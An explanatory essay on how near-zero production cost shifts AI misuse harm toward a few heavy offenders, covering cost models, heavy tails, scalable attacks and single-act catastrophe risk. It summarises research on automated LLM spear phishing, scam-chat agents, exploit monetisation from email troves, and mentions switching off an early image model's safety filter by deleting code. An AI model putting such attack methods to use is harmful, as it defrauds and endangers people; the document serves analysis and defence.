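# How near-zero production cost shifts harm from typical users to the most malicious few

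## What the claim says

People who study the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that making harm easier changes who causes it. When faking a photograph, writing a scam message or trying to break into a computer takes work, most people never do it, and even a determined person runs out of time. Once a tool makes each further attempt nearly effortless, people are limited only by their willingness to do harm. On this view, total harm depends mainly on the few people who want to do the most, and hardly at all on ordinary users.

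The claim concerns misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind strategy paper on very capable future systems, adds that the user must be going against the developer's intent. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly does harm its developer did not intend, and from structural risks, where the actions of many parties together cause harm and no single one is at fault. Because the claim is about malicious people, it has little bearing on those other two risks.

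### Fixed cost and marginal cost

Suppose someone wants to send a message by post to a thousand strangers. Writing the letter, finding the addresses and setting up a printer might cost $200 in money and time, whether they send one letter or ten thousand. This is the fixed cost. Each letter also needs paper, an envelope, a stamp and half a minute of folding, say $1 in all. This is the marginal cost, the money, time and skill needed to produce one more item once the tool exists. The thousand letters cost $1,200 in total. Email leaves the fixed cost at roughly $200 but lowers the marginal cost to perhaps a hundredth of a cent, so a thousand emails cost $200.10.

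The cost of *n* items is *F* + *mn*, where *F* is the fixed cost and *m* the marginal cost. A thousand letters cost six times as much as a thousand emails. A million letters cost $1,000,200, which few private people could pay, while a million emails cost $300. When *m* is close to zero, the fixed cost may still deter somebody from starting, but once they have started, cost gives them almost no reason to stop.

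Email did this decades ago for copies. A thousand different messages, each fitted to its reader, still took somebody weeks to write, and AI models have cut the cost of writing them. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell noted that a model from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, wrote 750 words for $0.002. At 150 words each, a thousand messages would have cost 40 cents. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI released a low-cost model called Luna in July 2026 at one-fifth the price of Sol, the strongest model in the same series, and cut Luna's price by 80 percent before the end of the month. If Sol's price held, Luna then cost one twenty-fifth as much. The fixed cost can be low too. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that only about one in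 twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it.

Cheap production isn't enough to make harm cheap, though. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a toxin's design is dangerous only if someone who has it can also produce and distribute the toxin, and that machine-written propaganda needs social media accounts that look authentic. Those inputs have their own marginal costs, which AI may not reduce. Cheaper production doesn't by itself lower the risk of arrest, either. So for any kind of harm, it is worth asking which step is still expensive.

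### Typical users and heavy tails

The typical user, also called the median user, is the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by motive and effort, from the least to the most inclined to do harm. The tail is the small group at the most inclined end. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme members are so large that they hold much of the total. Wealth is an example, since a billionaire who moves into a village of a thousand ordinary households will probably own most of the wealth there. Adult height is not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person in a group of a thousand accounts for little more than a thousandth of the group's combined height.

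Harmful output could follow either pattern. Suppose an image generator has a thousand users, of whom 989 make no harmful images in a year, ten make five each, and one makes 10,000. The mean is about ten images per user, but the median is zero. One person accounts for 99.5% of the total, and persuading the other ten offenders to stop would remove only 50 of the 10,050 images. The definition leaves open whether lower production costs create a tail like this one or mostly add people to the group of ten. Answering that requires an explicit model of effort and motive.

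### Three claims that people run together

The broad claim about cheap tools contains at least three narrower claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for support for all of them.

The *concentration claim* is that a few users produce most harmful items. Concentration means the share of all harmful items that comes from the most active few. Good evidence would be a record of who made what, in which the busiest 1% of offenders account for most of the items and their share rose as the tool got cheaper. The rise matters because output may have been just as lopsided when production was expensive. A record in which many people made one or two items each, and together outproduced the heavy users, would count against the claim. A cheaper tool could raise concentration by letting heavy users make more, or lower it by drawing in more users. Anderljung and Hazell expect language models (AI systems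 that write text) to increase the scale of propaganda campaigns and also, because campaigns need less manual labour, the number of propagandists.

It is hard to count how much harm each person does. One spammer may run five hundred accounts, which makes output look more spread out than it is, and a whole gang may share one login, which makes it look more concentrated. The number of items is also a poor measure of harm, since ten thousand scam emails that a filter catches probably do less harm than one fake nude of a pupil that spreads around a school. And the people who produce the most need not be the most malicious, as they may just have found a way to make money from it.

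The *single-act claim* is that one act by one user can outweigh all other harm combined, so the size of the worst event matters far more than the number of events. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each argued for a version of it. Evidence for it could include records of past attacks in which a handful of events caused most of the deaths, together with some reason to think that a lone person can now get the means to do something worse. The claim would be weaker if materials, laboratory skill or delivery firmly limited what one person can do, whatever software that person has, or if the small harms added up to more than the single act. A million frauds of $500 each, for example, come to half a billion dollars, and a single act would have to do more harm than that to outweigh them.

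Twenty years without a catastrophe do not rule out a high yearly risk. If the chance is the same every year, it could still be as high as 14%, because at that level about one in twenty such periods would pass without a catastrophe. When tools are improving, whether the chance stays constant is itself in dispute. Shah and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for developers, who have to prepare for the most severe harms before they have clear evidence that the dangerous capabilities exist.

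The *ability claim* is that cheap tools give the ability to do harm to people who previously had only the motive. It predicts new offenders, whereas the concentration claim predicts more output from the heaviest ones. Testing it means measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. People without a model still have search engines, textbooks and forums, so a chatbot explaining something dangerous is weak evidence of uplift. Much stronger evidence would be novices with a model finishing tasks that similar novices with only the internet could not, or investigators finding an untrained offender who had done what used to take an expert. If both groups of novices did equally well, or both got stuck at the same physical step, that would count against the claim, at least for that task and that model.

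None of the three claims implies another. Someone could accept that a few spammers send nearly all spam and still deny that any one message could do great damage. Another person could think that most harmful items come from a broad mass of casual users, yet worry most about one catastrophic act by a person who has never produced anything before. The ability claim can even conflict with the concentration claim. If a tool gives new skills to thousands of angry novices who each use them once, harm comes from more people than before. The ability claim therefore supports the broad claim only if the newly able are few and extreme, or if one of them can do enormous harm.

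### Where evidence can come from

Theorists can derive who will do the damage before any harm occurs, using assumptions about motive, cost and numbers, but the result is only as good as those assumptions. Surveys, which ask people what they have done or would do, describe typical people fairly well. However, a sample of a thousand will almost never include anyone from a group that makes up one person in a million, and anyone it did include would have strong reason to lie.

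Records such as server logs, spam traps, court files and companies' lists of banned accounts are better than self-reports at finding heavy users, because they cover what people did and not just what they admit to. But they only include behaviour that someone detected, so they may miss careful offenders. Case reports describe a single offender or group in detail. A solid case report can prove that something is possible, but hand-picked cases can't show how often it happens.

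Uplift trials come closest to isolating cause. Experimenters give some volunteers an AI model, leave others with only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. If they assign people at random, the model probably caused any sizeable difference between the groups. But the volunteers are not offenders, and they have only a few hours or weeks, while an obsessive might have years. Trials mainly test the ability claim and provide almost no evidence about concentration.

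Model tests do not include the human offender. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. In a dangerous capability evaluation, developers measure how well the model performs tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. A low score supports the argument that the model could not help much even if someone tried to misuse it. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. Shah and colleagues warn that outsiders may succeed where the testers failed, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. They propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately loosened version of them.

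A safeguard here is any measure that prevents harmful use of a system or makes it harder or less damaging. Shah and colleagues call these measures mitigations, and their examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, limiting powerful models to vetted users, and protecting the model from theft. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish usage restrictions, which block certain requests whoever makes them, from user restrictions, which shut out particular people such as known scammers. The distinction is useful for a claim about the few and the many because a usage restriction affects everyone. They report that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anyone running an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image model that users could download, could switch off its safety filter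 by deleting a few lines of code. A restriction can therefore reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between the two the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

### How many people use AI

All of this depends on the size of the population, since a tiny share of a huge number can still be a lot of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which gives a separate set of figures, counted anyone who had sent a message in the previous seven days as active and left out under-18s. The 1.2 billion may include some people twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage study that says people who have several accounts, or who visit from several devices without logging in, can be counted more than once.

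Microsoft estimates what share of the world's working-age population uses generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media on request. The share was 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and 18.8% in the second, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). A little over five billion people are between 15 and 64, so 18.8% is about one billion. The estimate has limitations. Microsoft scales it up from anonymized usage data on its own platforms, and its coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

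The market research firm EMARKETER forecasts a much higher figure of 2.39 billion people using generative AI each month in 2026 (*Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026*, 2026). EMARKETER counts monthly users, while OpenAI counts weekly users, and its definition of generative AI includes Google's AI search mode and Amazon's shopping assistant as well as chatbots (*Almost 2.4 Billion People Worldwide Will Use GenAI in 2026*, 2026).

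One billion is a reasonable round number for regular users, and perhaps a cautious one. If one user in a million wanted to do serious harm, that would be 1,000 people, or about 2,400 on EMARKETER's count. The result depends far more on the assumed share than on which count is used. At one in a hundred thousand, the same billion users would include 10,000 such people. Both counts may miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computer, and someone who wants to avoid a company's monitoring has a good reason to run one that way.

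## How output changes when each further item costs almost nothing

Whether a thousand ill-intentioned people among a billion users matter depends on how much each of them produces and how much everyone else produces. A simple model of effort can show when lower production costs increase the ill-intentioned users' share of output and when they don't.

### Effort and appetite

In the model, people first compare what one item is worth to them with what it costs them, counting time and money but also shame and the fear of arrest. If the cost is higher, they make nothing. Otherwise they make as many items as they want or as many as they have time for, whichever number is smaller. The number they would make if it took no effort is their appetite, *A*. For someone who will give *H* hours a year to items that take *t* hours each,

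output = min(*A*, *H*/*t*).

When each item takes a long time, *H*/*t* is smaller than appetite, so time limits output. As *t* approaches zero, *H*/*t* grows without bound and output comes to equal appetite. Two people who used to produce similar amounts because both ran out of hours can then produce very different amounts.

In an invented population of 100,000 casual offenders and 100 committed ones, each casual offender will spend up to ten hours a year making harmful items and wants at most ten. Each committed offender will spend up to 2,000 hours, the equivalent of a full-time job, and wants at most a million. If an item takes ten hours to make, the casual offenders make one each and the committed ones make 200 each, so the committed offenders produce 20,000 of the 120,000 items, or 17%. If an item takes one second, the casual offenders stop at ten each while the committed ones make a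 million each, which raises the committed offenders' share to 99%.

| Time per item | Casual offenders' total | Committed offenders' total | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100,000 | 20,000 | 17% |
| 1 hour | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 17% |
| 6 minutes | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 67% |
| 36 seconds | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 95% |
| 1 second | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 99% |

The first tenfold speed-up greatly increases harm without concentrating it, because everyone is short of time and so makes ten times as many items. Committed offenders' share of the harm starts to rise only when an item takes one hour, because casual offenders can then make as many as they want. It stops rising at about seven seconds an item, when committed offenders can too.

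The rise from 17% to 99% is the scale effect, in which lower cost removes the limit on how much one determined person can produce. But lower cost also brings in people who would not have bothered before, and this entry effect reduces the committed share. If 10 million more casual people join once an item takes a second to make, and each makes ten, they add 100 million items and the committed share falls to 50%. It would return to 17% with 50 million casual offenders in total, which is only one in twenty of a billion AI users.

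Whether so many would join depends on what had kept them out. A faster tool lets in people who were deterred by the ten hours, but it shouldn't make much difference to those deterred by disgust or the thought of a neighbour finding out.

The 99% also depends heavily on the assumption that each committed offender wants a million items. If they wanted only 1,000 each, they would make 100,000 items at one second an item, while the casual offenders would make a million. The committed offenders' share would then fall from 17% to 9%, even with nobody new joining. Cheap production therefore concentrates output among the people at the top only if they also want vastly more than everyone else does, that is, if appetite is heavy-tailed.

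### How unequal appetite has to be

A standard way to describe a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of people whose appetite exceeds *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. For α above 1, the most extreme fraction *f* of people hold this share of the total:

share = *f*^(1−1/α).

The top 1% hold 10% of all appetite when α = 2 and 66% when α = 1.1. Among a billion people, the top thousand (one in a million) would hold 0.1% of the total in the first case and about 28% in the second, an even larger ratio. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

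These shares describe how many items people want to make, but people can make that many only if they have the time. Suppose the least keen person wants to make one item and nobody has time for more than ten. With α = 1.1, the top 1% then make only about 3% of all items, because the time limit holds them to ten each, the same as many other people. Without the limit, they make 66%. With α = 2, removing the limit raises their share only from 5% to 10%.

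Much therefore depends on an exponent that is hard to know in advance. Records from when production was expensive are a poor guide to it, because a person who wanted a million items and a person who wanted fifty may both have made ten. A curve fitted to those records would probably make the tail look lighter than it is.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Cormac Herley of Microsoft studied the same kind of inequality from the victims' side. His *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) tries to explain why so many people neglect computer security and come to no harm. It separates scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they hit, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each victim. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) defines an attack as scalable if *C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*), meaning that attacking twice as many people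 costs far less than twice as much. Viruses and mass-mailed phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) meet this condition, but guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs does not, because the attacker has to find out each dog's name.

In a scalable attack, rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims, while costs grow more slowly. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley as telling a conference in 2010 that, in that case, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

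A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so needs victims who are worth much more than average. Such victims are rare. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The attacker also has to recognize them. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and one attack in 20 has to make money, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. Most people were therefore safe from careful attacks because they weren't worth the effort.

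Language models put that protection in doubt. Spear phishing, in which the message is written for one particular person, was one of Herley's examples of an attack that doesn't scale. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that looked up each target online, then wrote and sent an email. The 101 volunteers were split into four groups. In the group that got ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails from human experts and 54% for fully automated ones. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates may differ, but the gap in cost is so large that the automated emails wouldn't need to match the experts' click rate. Doing the tool's work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, while the tool did it for roughly four cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost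 of generating such an email at $0.002 to $0.004.

The 2024 test also put the cost of developing the tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of skilled work. Under its middle assumption about how many clicks lead to a payment, a scammer in a low-wage country would have to target about 10,000 people before the tool paid better than an ordinary job. A large fixed cost with a tiny marginal cost tends to concentrate output among high-volume senders, since somebody who wants to send only fifty emails won't build the tool. But if a developer sells the tool cheaply or gives it away, others avoid most of the fixed cost, and casual users can use it too.

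Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that the change goes well beyond email. Until now, they write, attackers have almost always had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. Ransomware takes the second approach, locking files and demanding payment regardless of who the victim is or what the files contain. A language model could instead read each victim's messages and work out what they would pay to keep private.

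Carlini and colleagues ran models over half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. With no human help, a model found evidence that an executive was having an affair. In a search for passwords, a model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional scanner found about 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the models cost $60 to $100. The researchers accept that some of their attacks are still too expensive to run widely, but they expect that to change, because a small model was already outperforming the original GPT-4 on this task at a hundredth of the price.

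Herley would add that the cost never reaches zero. If attacks were free, criminals would attack every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. Often the expensive part is getting the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", somebody who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule can be used only once or twice. On Herley's account, the supply of mules limits password thieves, so stealing more passwords doesn't help them. The profit estimates from the 2024 phishing test leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so they are probably too high.

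Romance-baiting scams have a similar limit. A stranger befriends the victim by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside the criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did scripted chat, while the other 13% managed the operation and took the victims' money. If the chat needed no labour and everything else took as much work as before, a gang that moved all its staff to the remaining tasks could handle at most about eight times as many victims.

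AI may already be good enough to handle the texting in a scam. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. At the end, 46% installed an app at the AI's request and 18% at the human's. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Yet none of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the model.

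Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of disruption in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found little. The gains were mostly in work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were already easy to find. In the model's terms, this is a modest scale effect and hardly any entry effect. However, the evidence comes from the low-level underground, not states or organized crime, and it misses loners who ask a chatbot instead of posting on a forum.

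Most of these limits apply to attackers who want money. As Herley points out, an attacker with another motive has often succeeded as soon as he gets in, and he doesn't need a money mule. This is a reason to expect the output model to fit malicious attackers better than those who want money.

### Whether distribution is the real limit

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think worries about cheap production mostly focus on the wrong step. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create, but argue that getting it into people's feeds costs far more and that AI does nothing to reduce that cost. One of their examples is the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The image was crude, and an old photograph of a bombing might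 have worked just as well. The fake spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made the account look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with large followings shared it.

The output model can account for delivery time. If an item takes a second to make but an hour to deliver, *t* is still about an hour. At that rate, total output is ten times higher than when production was slow, but the committed offenders still make 17% of it.

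For political propaganda, most of the later evidence supports them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also argue that the false stories people take in mostly fit what they already believe, so extra stories compete for the same readers.

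*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the research company Graphika, reviewed known influence operations and found that AI had made them faster and larger but hadn't won them much of a real audience. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts got minimal engagement, though a French government agency judged that it had achieved very high visibility. Poor quality doesn't always seem to be what limits such campaigns. *Generative propaganda* (2025) examines a Russia-linked site that published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, readers found these articles about as persuasive as those from before.

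"Distribution" may be the wrong name for the bottleneck, however, because getting a message displayed is cheap. A phone check is the usual barrier to opening a fake account, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the average price of getting past it as $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts ran advertisements from fake accounts they had bought and got 206,234 views for €130. Platforms do remove more fake accounts than they used to. Five weeks after the researchers bought fake likes and comments, about half of the accounts that had supplied them were gone, compared with 13% in 2024. But even if every account lasted only a month, paying the UK price of $0.10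 to get a new one past the phone check would not deter anyone with a budget.

Readers who care are much harder to buy. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study with almost the same title as the paper on the Russia-linked site, identifies social context as a key bottleneck on whether AI content resonates or spreads, in contrast to explanations based on quality, cost and distribution. If that is right, cheaper text and accounts will do little for a propagandist whose message people don't want to hear.

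Some propagandists have apparently responded to cheap production by producing less. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a company's analysis of pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X, describes operators who use AI to stand out from low-quality machine-made content and to avoid detection. According to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, these networks roughly halved their posting between 2024 and 2026 while using more images and more languages. The output model is wrong about this case because it treats appetite as a fixed number of items. These operators want influence, and a few believable posts may gain them more of it than many bad ones.

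AI could still make it easier to win an audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of swarms of AI agents that work together and imitate human social behavior. Such swarms would do some of the slow work of gaining trust, which mass-produced text alone does not do. The parts already exist, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Volume can also do damage when nobody believes the content. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes how quantity overwhelms people's attention and the filters that institutions rely on. For example, fake complaints can overwhelm a complaints office simply because staff have to open them.

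The objection is much weaker when the harm goes straight to the victim. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge this in two cases, fake sexual images of real people and scams with cloned voices, neither of which has to spread widely to do harm. One elderly couple paid scammers 21,000 Canadian dollars because they thought their son needed money for legal fees. The scammers had to reach only two people, and they did so by phone. Threats also go directly to their victims, who tend to read them.

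Spear phishing also goes straight to the victim, but Kapoor and Narayanan group it with disinformation. They argue that filters stop many of the messages, and that browsers and operating systems protect people who do click. But the researchers who ran the 2024 phishing test estimated that a sender can keep ahead of spam filters by buying a new web domain for about a dollar every hundred emails, which adds one cent to each. At that price, filters don't look like much of an obstacle. The test counted clicks and not thefts, so Kapoor and Narayanan may well be right that people who click are still protected.

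Intruders who attack computers directly don't depend on anyone's attention. Readers soon give up on propaganda, but a server keeps responding no matter how many requests it gets. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to find thousands of easy flaws in products that human attackers rarely found worth the effort because each has only thousands of users. An intruder who doesn't need to make money is still limited by the supply of vulnerable machines, so intrusion is one of the better candidates for a strong scale effect.

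Fake sexual images fit the concentration claim less well, even though the distribution objection fails for them. A thousand pupils who each make one image of a classmate may well do more harm than one obsessive who makes a thousand images of strangers. Much depends on how hard the tool is to misuse. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that requires specialist work to adapt a tool from harm that a public tool makes possible "out of the box", such as the sexualized images that people made with the Grok image generator on X in early 2026. Committed users will do most of the misuse if it takes weeks of tinkering, but casual users could easily account for most of the victims if it takes only one sentence typed into an app already on their phones.

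## The chance that someone commits the worst act

The output model counts items, so it is of little use when a single item is enough to cause the harm. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs to release a virus only once, so being able to release it many times adds little. For this kind of harm, total output matters less than whether anyone who could commit the act does so.

### How a single defector became dangerous

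In *Liars and Outliers*, a 2012 essay about his book of that name, Bruce Schneier divides people into cooperators, who follow a group's rules, and defectors, who break them. No society has got rid of its defectors, whatever mixture of morals, reputation, laws and security systems it used. Societies coped because one defector could do only so much damage, and Schneier worries that technology is changing that. A fishing community will survive if a few members take more than their share, until someone with driftnets can wipe out the stock alone. A country can survive the occasional terrorist with a machine gun, but perhaps not one with a nuclear weapon.

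Schneier (2013) then added group size to the argument in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*. As it gets easier for one member to destroy the group, and as the group grows, he wrote, "the odds of someone in the group doing it approaches certainty." He counts everyone on the planet as one group because the world is so interconnected, so everybody's safety depends on the least controlled person in the least controlled country. Bans and surveillance keep dangerous technology from amateurs better than from professionals, and neither works every time. The best option he offers is building systems that can survive an attack, but he expects this resilience only to buy time.

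Schneier was writing about future technology, such as a printer that lets a hobbyist make a lethal virus. He called it ridiculous to think that the terrorists of the day threatened civilization, in a country where more people die in car crashes every month than died on September 11, 2001. He gave no numbers, so his conclusion could come true in ten years or in a thousand, depending on how many people get such technology and how many of them would use it to kill.

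### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes the conditions under which the argument would work. He starts with the lucky fact that a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. He then imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out, and no government could have rid the world of glass and metal. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

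Most people would never use such a device, but that would not prevent disaster if a few did. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even if they would lose a great deal themselves. He argues that people vary so much that some fraction of them will choose any given act, however immoral or self-defeating. They don't need to share a cause or want the world to end. If a few hundred people each destroy a city for their own reasons, civilization may not survive.

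Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing while three conditions last, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. The conditions, which he together calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", are that states can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, that countries have no reliable way of solving problems that need all of them to cooperate, and that people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it's false.

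Ease of use matters less than it may seem. In one of Bostrom's variations, five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and he thinks most cities might well escape destruction. In another, the same effort produces a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. Civilization would then probably last only a few years, because only one team anywhere has to succeed.

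Bostrom also thinks ordinary people can matter more than the malicious few. He describes another kind of vulnerability, illustrated by a much worse version of global warming, in which each person gains a little from doing something slightly harmful and the combined effect is ruinous. If only a small fraction of the people able to drive chose to do so, their emissions wouldn't be a problem. This kind of vulnerability differs because the harmful act appeals to people with normal motives, who would drive but wouldn't blow up a city.

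### The at-least-one formula

Suppose that everyone with access to some catastrophic technology has the same small chance *p* of using it during a given period. The chance that one particular person doesn't use it is 1 − *p*. If *N* people decide independently, the chance that none of them uses it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*pN*), where *pN* is the expected number of people who act.

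| Chance per person | 1 million people | 100 million people | 1 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If the average chance that a person commits the worst act is one in 100 million, giving the technology to a hundred times as many people can turn an unlikely event into a probable one. Another tenfold increase then makes it almost certain, even though nobody has become more malicious. The typical person hardly affects the result. If ten people in a billion are sure to act and everyone else is sure not to act, the average chance is still one in 100 million, but the median is zero.

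This model requires only one person who wants to commit the act once, whereas in the output model cheap tools concentrate harm only if a few people want to produce an enormous amount. Lower cost matters here because it raises *N*, the number of people with access.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the formula year by year. If *E* people have the means to end civilization and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Civilization then has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(*EP*) years. With 10,000 such people and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, that is about 700 years, but civilization still has a 1% chance of ending within the first ten.

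To gauge how large *E* might become, Sotos counted the names that appeared on five or more articles about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If all of them had the means, the 700 years would shrink to about 39. Sotos doesn't suggest that they all do, and he notes that far fewer people engineer organisms.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that everyone with access who tries to cause harm succeeds. Sotos states this openly. In his model the technology never fails once somebody triggers it, and *E* includes only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it. Real attempts can fail, which lowers the risk. If a billion people each have a *p* of one in 100 million, ten of them would be expected to try. The chance of at least one success is over 99.99% if every attempt works, but about 1% if only one in a thousand does.

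Independence is a strong assumption, because nobody knows what *p* is. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in 100 billion. For a billion people, the formula gives near certainty at the higher value and 1% at the lower, so the overall chance is about 50%. Putting the average of the two values, about one in 20 million, into the formula would instead give near certainty. Large numbers of people make an event certain only if each person's chance is independent of the others', and it isn't if one unknown fact, such as whether the task is possible at all, determines the outcome for everyone.

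People also copy each other. Bostrom expects many more people to think of destroying a city after someone has done it. Copying could matter a great deal for easy nukes, where the disaster takes hundreds of attackers, but it wouldn't matter if a single attack ended civilization.

The same arithmetic limits how much the risk falls when there are fewer malicious people. Halving *p* nearly halves the risk when *pN* is far below one, but when *pN* is ten, it lowers the risk only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by perhaps 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology, so one, ten, a hundred and a thousand are about equally likely.

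Suppose the residual is 8,000 people, or one in a million of the world's population. On Bostrom's assumption, the chance that 8,000 are enough is proportional to the logarithm of 8,000, which is 3.9. Halving the residual to 4,000 people lowers the logarithm to 3.6, so the risk falls by about 8%.

### What anyone knows about *p*

Nobody has measured *p* for an act of mass destruction, so the published values are guesses. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act if they had the means, whatever the punishment. Sotos cites a 2013 model by Cooper, which assumed that each person has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a biological weapon, and also tries values as low as one in a billion. Bostrom's figure is a share of people, while the others are yearly rates. In a population of a billion, Bostrom's figure implies at least a thousand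 people who would act, and Sotos's lowest rate implies about one attack a year.

Surveys of destructive attitudes may not narrow down *p* much, because wanting to tear down institutions is a long way from wanting to kill people. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues study the "need for chaos". *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* quotes their definition, a desire for "a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures". Someone who scores high may do nothing worse than cast a protest vote. Petersen and colleagues regard the need for chaos as a mindset, not a stable personality trait, and it may develop when people who care a lot about status feel rejected or when people think their position is under threat. If that is right, *p* depends partly on how a society treats its members.

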